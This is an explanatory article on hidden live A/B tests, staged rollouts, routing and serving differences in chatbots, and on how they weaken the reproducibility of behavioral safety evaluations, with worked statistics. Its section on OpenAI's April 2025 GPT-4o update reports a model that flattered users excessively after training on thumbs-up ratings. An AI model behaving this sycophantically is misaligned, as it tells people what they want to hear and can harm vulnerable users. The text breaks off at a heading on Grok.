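# Hidden live experiments on chatbot users and the reproducibility of behavioral evaluations

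## How users of one chatbot come to be served different systems

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they receive. Most people use a chatbot through its chat interface, which is a website or app. Developers and most researchers instead send prompts through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another directly.

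Companies change their chatbots often, and a change does not always reach everybody at the same time. Two people who open the same app on the same day may therefore be talking to different variants, which are different configurations of the chatbot under the same product name. This can happen because the company has split its users to compare two versions, because it is partway through a release, or because something has broken. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), so even an experiment on one percent of them would give more than nine million people a different variant from the rest.

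Few users have reason to notice the differences between variants, which matter more to anyone measuring how a chatbot behaves. A behavioral evaluation tests what a chatbot does in response to prompts, such as how often it flatters, refuses or gives dangerous advice. For example, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) scored ChatGPT's replies on eight behaviors, including referring the user to help. The score from such a test is reported under the product's name but describes only the variant that gave the answers.

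### The layers of a chatbot

The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A good deal of other software sits between the user and the weights. Wang and colleagues divide the whole system into nine layers and note how much of each an outside tester can see or hold fixed.

| Layer | What it does | What an outside tester can see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Turns typed text into a request | Can send identical plain text every time |
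| Account and routing | Reads the subscription tier, experiment group and feature settings, and chooses a path for the request | Can see the tier, but not the experiment group or the path |
| User context | Adds custom instructions, memory and earlier conversation | Can switch off the visible personalization |
| Company instructions | Add a system prompt, a hidden text that tells the model how to behave | Has only publicly circulating copies, which may be incomplete or out of date |
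| Inference settings | Control how much chance enters the choice of words, and how long the model reasons before it answers | Can adjust many of them through the API; in the chat interface the company chooses the defaults |
| Serving | Spreads requests over machines, groups them and stores intermediate results | Cannot see it |
| Model weights | Compute the answer | Can see a product name, but not the exact version |
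| Tools | Search the web and carry out other tasks for the model | Can switch off tools in ChatGPT and Claude, but not web search in Gemini |
| Output processing | Formats the answer and may filter it | Can strip the formatting, but cannot see the filters |

A change in any layer that affects the answers makes a new variant, even if the weights stay the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had three such changes in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to them. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.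 On April 16, the company added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, one of their evaluations showed a 3% drop for two models.

None of the three changes altered the model's weights. Each affected a different set of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like evidence of a general, inconsistent decline.

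Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes more coarsely, into changes to the model, to the system around it (prompts, filters, tools, routing) and to the surface through which people reach it. Current rules for AI companies apply mainly to the model, they point out, but much of what alters a chatbot's behavior happens outside it.

### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two or more variants and compares the users' behavior. Each group, with its variant, is called an arm of the test. The documentation of Statsig, which sells software for running such tests, is a good guide to the mechanics. OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig in September 2025, and Statsig's platform had already "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly", according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*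 (2025).

Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* sets out the assignment in steps. The platform gives each experiment its own salt, a string of characters that serves only to make this experiment's split differ from every other. When a user arrives, the software combines the salt with the user's ID and passes both through SHA-256, a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software then divides the number by 10,000 (by 1,000 for some kinds of experiment) and keeps the remainder, which is the user's bucket:

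bucket = SHA-256(salt, user ID) mod 10,000

Suppose the company gives buckets 0 to 4,999 the existing system prompt and buckets 5,000 to 9,999 a new one. A user whose number ends in 7342 is in bucket 7,342 and gets the new prompt. The program does this with a feature flag, a named setting that the server checks before it assembles the request. The user's screen can look the same with either prompt.

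The company can also bypass the hash. Statsig first checks a list of overrides that assign particular IDs to a particular group, so a company can place any account it chooses in any group. Other rules, called holdouts, keep some users out of experiments so they keep getting the default.

Once the flag has taken effect, the platform logs an exposure, a record that this user encountered this arm. VanHaren (2024), in *Building an experimentation platform*, explains that Statsig waits until then because, if only a tenth of users encounter a change, counting the rest adds noise and delays a clear result. The company then compares the arms on whatever it has chosen to record. For new ChatGPT models, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company can release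 the new variant to everyone if it does well, or drop it if not.

Because each experiment has its own salt, a user's assignment in one is independent of their assignment in another. Ten simultaneous experiments with two arms each would divide users among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The number on a real platform is harder to estimate, since platforms can make experiments mutually exclusive and many experiments never affect what the model writes.

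Assignment is usually sticky, meaning that a user stays in the same arm for the whole experiment. Hashing does this without a stored list of assignments, because the same ID and salt always give the same bucket. Spotify, which also sells experimentation software, gives two reasons for sticky assignment: people who see a feature appear, vanish and reappear may behave differently because of the inconsistency, and the statistical comparison assumes that each person had one consistent experience.

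Users do not always stay in the arm they were first assigned to. For people who have not logged in, the software must rely on something like a browser cookie, and the assignment breaks when they clear their cookies or change device, according to Spotify's *What is a Deterministic Assignment?* Optimizely, another testing platform, warns customers in *How bucketing works* that changing the share of users in a running test can also move people between arms.

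These methods come from the web, where companies have long tested page designs and recommendations on live visitors. Spotify (2020) described a similar system of salts and buckets two years before ChatGPT existed, and it now runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. Statsig's founder had spent a decade in consumer engineering at Meta. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the variant, so a company can attribute a difference in their behavior to the change rather than to the season or the type of customer. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) at Meta call such tests the basis of product decisions. They also warn that searching through enough metrics and time windows will turn up a result that looks significant by chance, and they want the company to fix its launch criteria before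 the experiment begins.

### Six reasons why two users get different variants

A single variant can give different answers to the same question because the model chooses its words partly at random. Differences between variants add to this variation and arise in six ways, one of which is a randomized experiment. The company running an experiment knows which variant each user received because the platform logs it, but users normally cannot look this up. Users can guess that a comparison is under way if the app asks them to choose between two answers. Wang and colleagues tested chat interfaces using several accounts per company and found no significant effect of the account, but they could not rule out that experiments had influenced their results.

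In a staged rollout, the company has already decided to release a change and gives it to a growing share of users until everyone has it. VanHaren writes that on Statsig's platform a 30% rollout goes to the first 30% of buckets, so the same people stay included as the share grows. The variants coexist only for a while, but several can follow one another quickly. OpenAI began to release an update of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. It changed the system prompt late on April 27 to curb the model's flattery, and on April 28 it began a return to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. Within five days, users of "GPT-4o" were served the old model, the new model, and the new model with a changed prompt. Users can learn of a rollout if the company announces it, but it is often harder for them to tell whether it has reached their own account.

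Some products contain a router, software that decides message by message which model answers. Two people with identical accounts may therefore get different models because they worded a question differently, and one conversation may contain replies from more than one model. The company can record each choice, but users can see it only if the interface displays it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model companies and found that none disclosed the choice to developers in its API responses.

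Differences between account types are the easiest to discover, since companies use them to sell subscriptions. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 Sol model to ChatGPT in July 2026, it said in the release notes that free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who had not logged in would not get it. In workplaces, access could also depend on the administrator's settings, so an employee may need to ask someone else which models the account can use.

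Cost-saving substitution is the hardest to establish. A provider might answer with a cheaper model than the one it named, or with a compressed copy of the named model. The usual method of compression is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and can alter the answers. Quantization is normal engineering practice, but it raises doubts when the provider does not disclose it. Abraham and Bucknall found that of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI published the precision at which it ran each model. Customers of the other six have no published figure to check, though this does not show that those companies substitute anything.

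Anthropic has denied the broader suspicion, stating in 2025 that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Only the operator can confirm such a statement directly. Some changes are also hard to classify as substitution. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced reasoning effort, which gave users somewhat weaker answers in return for speed and slower consumption of their usage limits, and it explained the trade in a dialog inside the product.

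Lastly, users may be served different systems because of faults that even the company may not know about at first. Three overlapping bugs affected Claude in August and September 2025. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, pointed out that this routing was also sticky, so a session that had gone to the wrong place kept going there. Some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing wrong. InfoQ quotes Anthropic as admitting that the mixture of symptoms "didn't point to any single cause". Users can notice that something is wrong, but they learn what it was only if the company finds the fault and publishes an account of it.

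### Pinned snapshots and aliases

Developers who use an API can protect themselves against some of these changes by choosing a pinned snapshot, a model version that the provider promises not to alter and that often has a date in its name. An alias is a name that can later point to a different model. Google offers aliases for its Gemini models and, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, redirects them automatically whenever a new stable version comes out. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under the name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

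A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. In Anthropic's API, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its names between the two releases. Pinning a snapshot fixes the weights, which are the most important layer of the system. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, however, the request router, the safety filters and the software that selects each word can still change, and these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior.

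The protection is weaker still for the models that run in chat interfaces. OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the API page for its chat model, lists only the name "chat-latest", with no dated snapshot. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of an earlier chat model so that the model studied in published research would remain available after the chat model changed. The user did not mind the system prompt staying secret as long as it did not change. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, and found that none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

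### What "hidden" means

A variant can be hidden from a user in three ways. The user may not know that a test is taking place. The user may know that the company runs tests and gradual releases, but not which arm or stage their account is in. Or the company may change the product without telling anyone, which Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update when the change materially affects behavior. OpenAI's April 2025 update came close to the third case. The company expected the change to be subtle, did not announce it in advance, and later conceded that it had said too little in its release notes.

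"Hidden" here means that the user does not know about the change, whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone. It therefore also covers faults that nobody has noticed yet. Some changes are not hidden. Claude Code users who read the dialog in March 2026 knew that the default effort had dropped and could raise it again, although most left it where it was.

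## What hidden variants do to a test result

When a company serves several variants under one name, the product's rate of bad behavior is an average over all of them. Each variant counts in proportion to its share of users:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here w₁ is the share of users who have variant 1, p₁ is the fraction of prompts on which that variant misbehaves, and p is the misbehavior rate over all users, assuming everyone sends about the same number and kind of prompts. If assignment is sticky, a tester with one account measures the rate for the variant assigned to that account rather than p, usually without knowing which variant it is.

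An invented example shows how far apart these numbers can be. Suppose 95% of users have variant A, which gives dangerous advice on 0.2% of test prompts. The other 5% are in an experiment with variant B, which gives it on 4%. The rate over all users is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.19% + 0.20% = 0.39%

About half of all failures occur among 5% of users. A tester who sends enough prompts from one account will find a failure rate of about 0.2% or about 4%. Either figure is correct for that account, but 0.2% is half the overall rate and 4% is ten times the overall rate.

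### How many accounts it takes to reach a rare variant

Using several accounts makes a tester more likely to encounter a given variant. If the company assigns accounts independently and a share w of them get the variant, the probability that n accounts all miss it is (1 − w)ⁿ. For variant B and five accounts, this is 0.95⁵, or 77%. A tester needs 59 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one of them has B.

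| Share of users with the variant | Chance that five accounts all miss it | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 99% | 1,197 |

The last row applies to a failure that appears only when a user is in the 5% arms of two independent experiments at once. Those users make up 0.25% of the total (0.05 × 0.05).

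A tester needs 59 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one in an experiment that covers 5% of users, and few outside testers have that many. Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of chatbots with their APIs is among the more careful, had five for ChatGPT and three each for Claude and Gemini. To see whether the account mattered, they asked three accounts per company the same 200 questions from a social bias test, three times each. The ChatGPT accounts answered 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8% correctly. Differences at least that large would arise about 8% of the time if the accounts were alike, and the Claude and Gemini accounts differed even less. This is fair evidence against large differences between the variants that most people have, but weak evidence about small experiments, because three accounts would all miss an experiment on 5% of users 86% of the time.

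### Why more prompts on the same accounts help little

All the prompts from one account go to the same variant, and after the first few hundred they add little information about the other variants. Sending 1,000 prompts from each of five accounts is therefore a poor substitute for opening more accounts, even though it is cheaper.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, and they measure it with the design effect. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations in each group and r, the intraclass correlation, is the proportion of the total variance that lies between groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations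 that would give the same precision.

In the example, the groups are accounts. The variance between them is 0.95 × 0.05 × (0.04 − 0.002)², or 0.0000686. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 0.39% is 0.0039 × 0.9961, or 0.00388. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 0.018. With 1,000 prompts per account, even this small r produces a design effect of about 18.6, so the 5,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 270 independent ones. Sending 50,000 prompts from the same five accounts would raise this to about 282. No number of prompts from five accounts can raise it above five divided by r, or about 283. If 5,000 different accounts sent one prompt each, the prompts would be equivalent to the full 5,000 independent ones.

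A tester who overlooks this will publish a result that looks much more certain than it is. Most often, all five accounts have variant A, and the tester finds about ten failures in 5,000 prompts. The standard 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.1% to 0.37%, which excludes the true rate of 0.39%. A margin of error that allowed for the prompts being grouped by account would be about 4.3 times as wide, 4.3 being the square root of the design effect.

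Counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent is a known error. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, calls it pseudoreplication. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how alike the scores within each group are. If the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. However, this correction depends on differences that appear in the data. If all five accounts have variant A, their scores agree and the correction is close to zero. *GYROval* also warns that such corrections tend to make margins too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

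This matters less when the variants behave similarly. If B misbehaved on 0.3% of prompts instead of 4%, r would be about 0.00002, and the 5,000 prompts would give as much information as almost 4,900 independent ones. If the company chose the variant separately for each message, r would be zero and one account would be enough. An outside tester usually doesn't know how much the variants differ or what share of accounts gets each one, so can calculate r only for assumed values.

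The risk is greatest when a test finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that 520 independent prompts will produce no failures 59% of the time if the true failure rate is one in a thousand. Grouping prompts by account makes this result even more likely. Suppose variant A never gives dangerous advice, all the failures come from variant B, and the overall failure rate is 0.2%. A test with 5,000 independent prompts would then find no failures about once in 22,000 attempts. If the same number of prompts came from five accounts, the test would find no failures 77% of the time.

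### What a failed reproduction is worth

Hidden variants also change what a tester should conclude when a reported failure does not recur. Suppose a user in B truthfully reports that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, and someone else tries the same kind of prompt 50 times on an ordinary account. The checker probably has A, which will usually produce nothing in 50 tries. The chance of seeing nothing is

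0.95 × 0.998⁵⁰ + 0.05 × 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose the checker initially gives the report a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is false, the chatbot never behaves as reported. The check fails 87% of the time if the report is true and always fails if it is false. By Bayes' rule, fifty failed attempts should lower the checker's belief only slightly, from 50% to 0.87 / (0.87 + 1), or about 46%.

A failed check would be much stronger evidence if the checker could select variant B. Fifty attempts on B produce nothing only 13% of the time, so a failed check should lower the belief from 50% to about 11.5%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A failed check provides 0.2 bits on a random account and 2.9 bits on B.

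More attempts on the same account do not solve the problem. If only B ever gives the dangerous advice, a checker with one random account can never justifiably lower the belief below about 49%, because there is a 95% chance that the account does not have B. If A also gives it, at a rate of 0.2%, a checker who makes enough attempts will eventually see a failure, but will conclude that it is twenty times rarer than it was for the person who reported it. Spreading the 50 attempts over 50 accounts lowers the belief only to 45%, because so few prompts fail overall. The checker needs many accounts and many attempts on each. With 50 attempts on each of 59 accounts, the chance of missing a true report falls to about 0.02%.

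Kaur similarly argues that when skilled testers adapt each prompt to the previous reply, a hundred prompts count as one trial, and an independent repetition has to start again with nothing carried over. A variant assigned to an account can persist from one attempt to the next, even if the tester opens a new chat each time.

A check that reproduces the advice is much more informative than one that doesn't. A single confirmed instance on any account disproves the claim that the chatbot never gives the advice, although it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives it or to whom.

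The calculation also depends on which alternative the checker considers. If the alternative is that everyone has variant A and the user met one of its rare failures, the failed check lowers the belief only to 49%. Neither calculation justifies believing every report. A checker who already doubted a report should still doubt it after a failed check, but should not count the check as much additional evidence.

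### Random wording and server arithmetic

Even a single variant gives inconsistent answers, partly because of the random choice of words. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refused harmful requests and found that asking only once misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. Verdicts flipped at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0.

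Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can get different answers because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is, affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and everything after it may then differ.

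The company asked one of the Qwen models for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ruled out batch effects by sending each request alone and found that answers could still diverge when the server reused stored computations for the beginning of a prompt.

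Providers could remove much of this noise, but doing so can reduce output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports one test in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. Testers also cannot always set the temperature to 0. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), developers cannot set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

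Unlike a hidden variant, this kind of noise affects each request separately, so it tends to average out. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a set of safety tests with no random choice of words. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed, but the changes in opposite directions almost cancelled. A sticky variant shifts every answer on an account in the same direction, so repeating the test does not reduce the error. Fixing the seed of the random number generator deals with the choice of words, and making the arithmetic independent of the batch deals with the numerical noise, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but neither changes which arm of the experiment an account is in.

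The averaging is less dependable when models reason at length, because a small early difference has more time to grow. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The variation disappeared when the model calculated with more digits.

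The software that runs the model can make a larger and more consistent difference. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on five widely used serving programs and a reference program, with the hardware and settings fixed. The choice of program shifted one model's score on a mathematics test by as much as 16.6 points, and its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training by 8.9 points. Some of the gap came from defaults that users of the programs could correct, and some from shortcuts that make the programs faster. If a company ran two groups of users' requests on different programs for weeks at a time, the groups would have different variants.

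Ordinary noise and a change of variant can be told apart in a real chat interface if the tester repeats the questions often enough. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. The chatbots scored 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5, and 15 imaginary reforms from 1 to 5. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average, which is a measure of the noise. Three shifts stood out against it:

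- Mistral's chatbot became less confident, by about one point out of five, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new system. The main visible signs were a renamed option and the disappearance of another. Mistral moved its users in phases, so others were still on the old system.
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and rated the reforms lower on six days. On those days it also gave August 2026, instead of January, as the date when its knowledge ended.
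- Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days shortly before Anthropic released its successor. It described itself exactly as before, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

The Mistral case also shows that agreement between repeated runs is poor protection against hidden changes. After the move, the two daily runs agreed better than before, so someone who checked the chatbot by asking twice would have found it more reliable and seen no sign that a different system was answering. Vasilyev still judged the chatbots' opinions to be fairly stable overall. The study followed one user over time, so it does not show whether other users saw the Claude shifts on the same days. Vasilyev picked out the five unusual Opus days after seeing the data, but all the days before the release, taken together, differed significantly from all the days after it on 11 of 12 measures.

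### Whether a pinned snapshot solves the problem

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by testing a pinned snapshot through the API instead of using the chat interface. Everyone who names the snapshot gets the same weights, so nobody needs 59 accounts, and another laboratory can repeat the test next month. A pinned snapshot is the right choice for comparing two ways of prompting a model, or for checking a program built on that snapshot.

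Developers cannot always pin a model, however, and a company's promise not to alter one has limits. All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined had versioned names in their APIs, but only five documented a snapshot that developers could pin, and only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently referred to. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had impaired how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, and advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations, although the models' names had not changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model that Anthropic had promised not to alter, but still treated the date as part of what it was measuring and compared answers from June and August to check for drift.

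A harder problem is that even a perfectly fixed snapshot may not resemble what people use. Suppose the snapshot in the worked example is identical to variant A. A million prompts would put its failure rate at 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.01 points, and any other laboratory would get the same result. The rate for the product's users would still be 0.39%, and the test would contain no sign of the variant responsible for half the failures. Repeating a test in its original setting cannot establish context validity, Wang and colleagues' term for whether a measurement made in one setting holds in another.

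Kaur's general argument about test prompts applies equally to variants. Finding no harm in a sample from one distribution sets no upper limit on the harm in another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. A researcher who tests a snapshot needs such a reason before drawing conclusions about the app, such as a company's statement that the app runs the same configuration or a direct comparison of the two. Without one, the comparisons made so far are a reason for caution. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences between API and app in all four models it tested.

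Testing the API's "chat-latest" alias, which follows the model in ChatGPT, brings a researcher closer to the product but makes the result harder to repeat. OpenAI's changelog records a release or update of that alias on May 5, May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Someone who tested it in early May and tried to repeat the work at the end of November would have been testing a model several versions newer. Each time, OpenAI recommended that developers use a different model from the alias's for their own products. The alias also gives researchers only one model at a time, and they can't use it to select the arms of an experiment in the app.

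## Experiments on users that companies have acknowledged

Most of what users and outside testers know about live experiments comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI described one of its tests after the model that did well in it turned out to have problems. An Anthropic engineer confirmed one of that company's tests after a customer noticed it. Meta and Chai Research, which makes a companion app, published their experiments as research.

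### The A/B test behind the GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model flattered people. It was one of five major updates OpenAI had made to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, engineers tried many small training changes separately, combined the ones they wanted, and tested the resulting model.

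OpenAI's offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to measure skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers also talked to the model to judge whether it behaved as it should, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but more to track its overall progress than to decide on a release. If a model passed the safety checks and looked like an improvement, OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test.

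The April model did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions. It released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

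OpenAI traced the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the engineers had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers. The company believes this score and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the engineers tested it alone.

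The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, which were also used in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and that model then scores higher on a test that counts their ratings. More users or a longer test would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected it.

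OpenAI watched early usage for two days before it began to undo the release. Its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The longer account of May 2 made more specific promises:

- to treat problems of behavior, including personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looks good
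- to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- to give more weight to hands-on testing
- to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release
- to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to announce updates did not cover A/B tests in progress. The company also did not say how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had tried the model in its A/B test, or for how long.

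### What OpenAI employees said about the decision

Seven months later, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described how OpenAI had chosen the April update. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidates for the update. They chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave these to some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

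HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said they thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The managers nevertheless based their decision on the performance figures.

This differs from OpenAI's own account that sycophancy had not been explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team opened the channel after the formal tests, but according to the article, the channel was opened before the decision. The employees' version comes from several people, most of them unnamed. In both versions, some testers had misgivings, and the A/B test data outweighed them.

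The investigation also shows that OpenAI cared whether people came back, though the company's published account mentions only "usage patterns". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that measuring use at all had been controversial inside the company in early 2023, but by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to a product they find useful, which is a reasonable argument for most software.

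But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot more, but the finding does mean that a higher return rate is not by itself evidence that users are better off. The researchers published these findings in March 2025, a month before HH's release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that a proposal to suggest breaks during very long sessions made no progress for months.

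OpenAI rolled users back to a version from late March, called GG internally, which it described as more balanced. But chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG was probably also the control arm in HH's A/B test, because it was the version in use. If so, the test compared one sycophantic model with another. Because an A/B test measures only the difference between two variants, a company that releases a slightly more flattering model each time can find a small change in every test even when the total change over a year is large. An evaluation with a fixed scale, applied to every version, would reveal the drift. Anthropic developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

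OpenAI later set February 13, 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o altogether, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI remained interested in return visits after its promises of May 2025. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Two tests of Claude Code

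Anthropic's acknowledged tests were narrower. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which it writes a plan for the user to approve before it changes any files. In March 2026, a user posted that the plans had become terse. The engineer responsible then confirmed that this was an experiment with several variants. The strictest limited plans to 40 lines, and a few thousand users had received it. Shorter plans use less of a subscriber's allowance for a given period, so the engineer hypothesized that they might let people work for longer before reaching their rate limit. The engineer ended the test.

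The user later removed the technical details from the post, so the engineer's confirmation is now the main evidence. It is good evidence because the engineer ran the experiment and could confirm what a user could only infer from the style of the plans. But it is one employee's brief statement, with an approximate number for one arm.

This was a harder case for outside testers than a new model, because the output could change while the product's name and the underlying model stayed the same. The arm was also small. If Claude Code had a million users, the 3,000 in the arm would have been 0.3% of them, and a tester would have needed about 1,000 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one in it. Shorter text may also affect the quality of the work. After Anthropic capped the length of Claude Code's replies in April 2026, performance dropped on one of the company's own evaluations.

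A second test, in April 2026, changed who could use Claude Code but not how it behaved. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, April 22, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pricing page had stopped listing the tool under the $20-a-month Pro plan and now listed it only under the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic had not announced the change. Its head of growth wrote on X that the company was running a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and that existing subscribers were unaffected.

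Willison doubted the figure, because everyone Willison had talked to saw the new page and the Internet Archive had saved a copy of it. The old page was back within hours. The head of growth then explained that changing the public page and the documentation had been a mistake, since 98% of new customers were not in the experiment. That explanation reconciles the 2% figure with what people saw. It also suggests, as Willison pointed out, that the test continued after the old page returned. The head of growth said the company ran the test because usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since it designed its plans (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

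The two tests affect research differently. People in the sign-up test could find out whether they had Claude Code by trying to open it, and those who had it would get the same answers as any other subscriber with the same configuration. People in the plan-mode test had Claude Code but could easily have mistaken its short plans for its normal behavior. The sign-up test caused far more public anger than its size would suggest, largely because Anthropic accidentally showed the test to people who were not in it.

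### Grok's silent rollout

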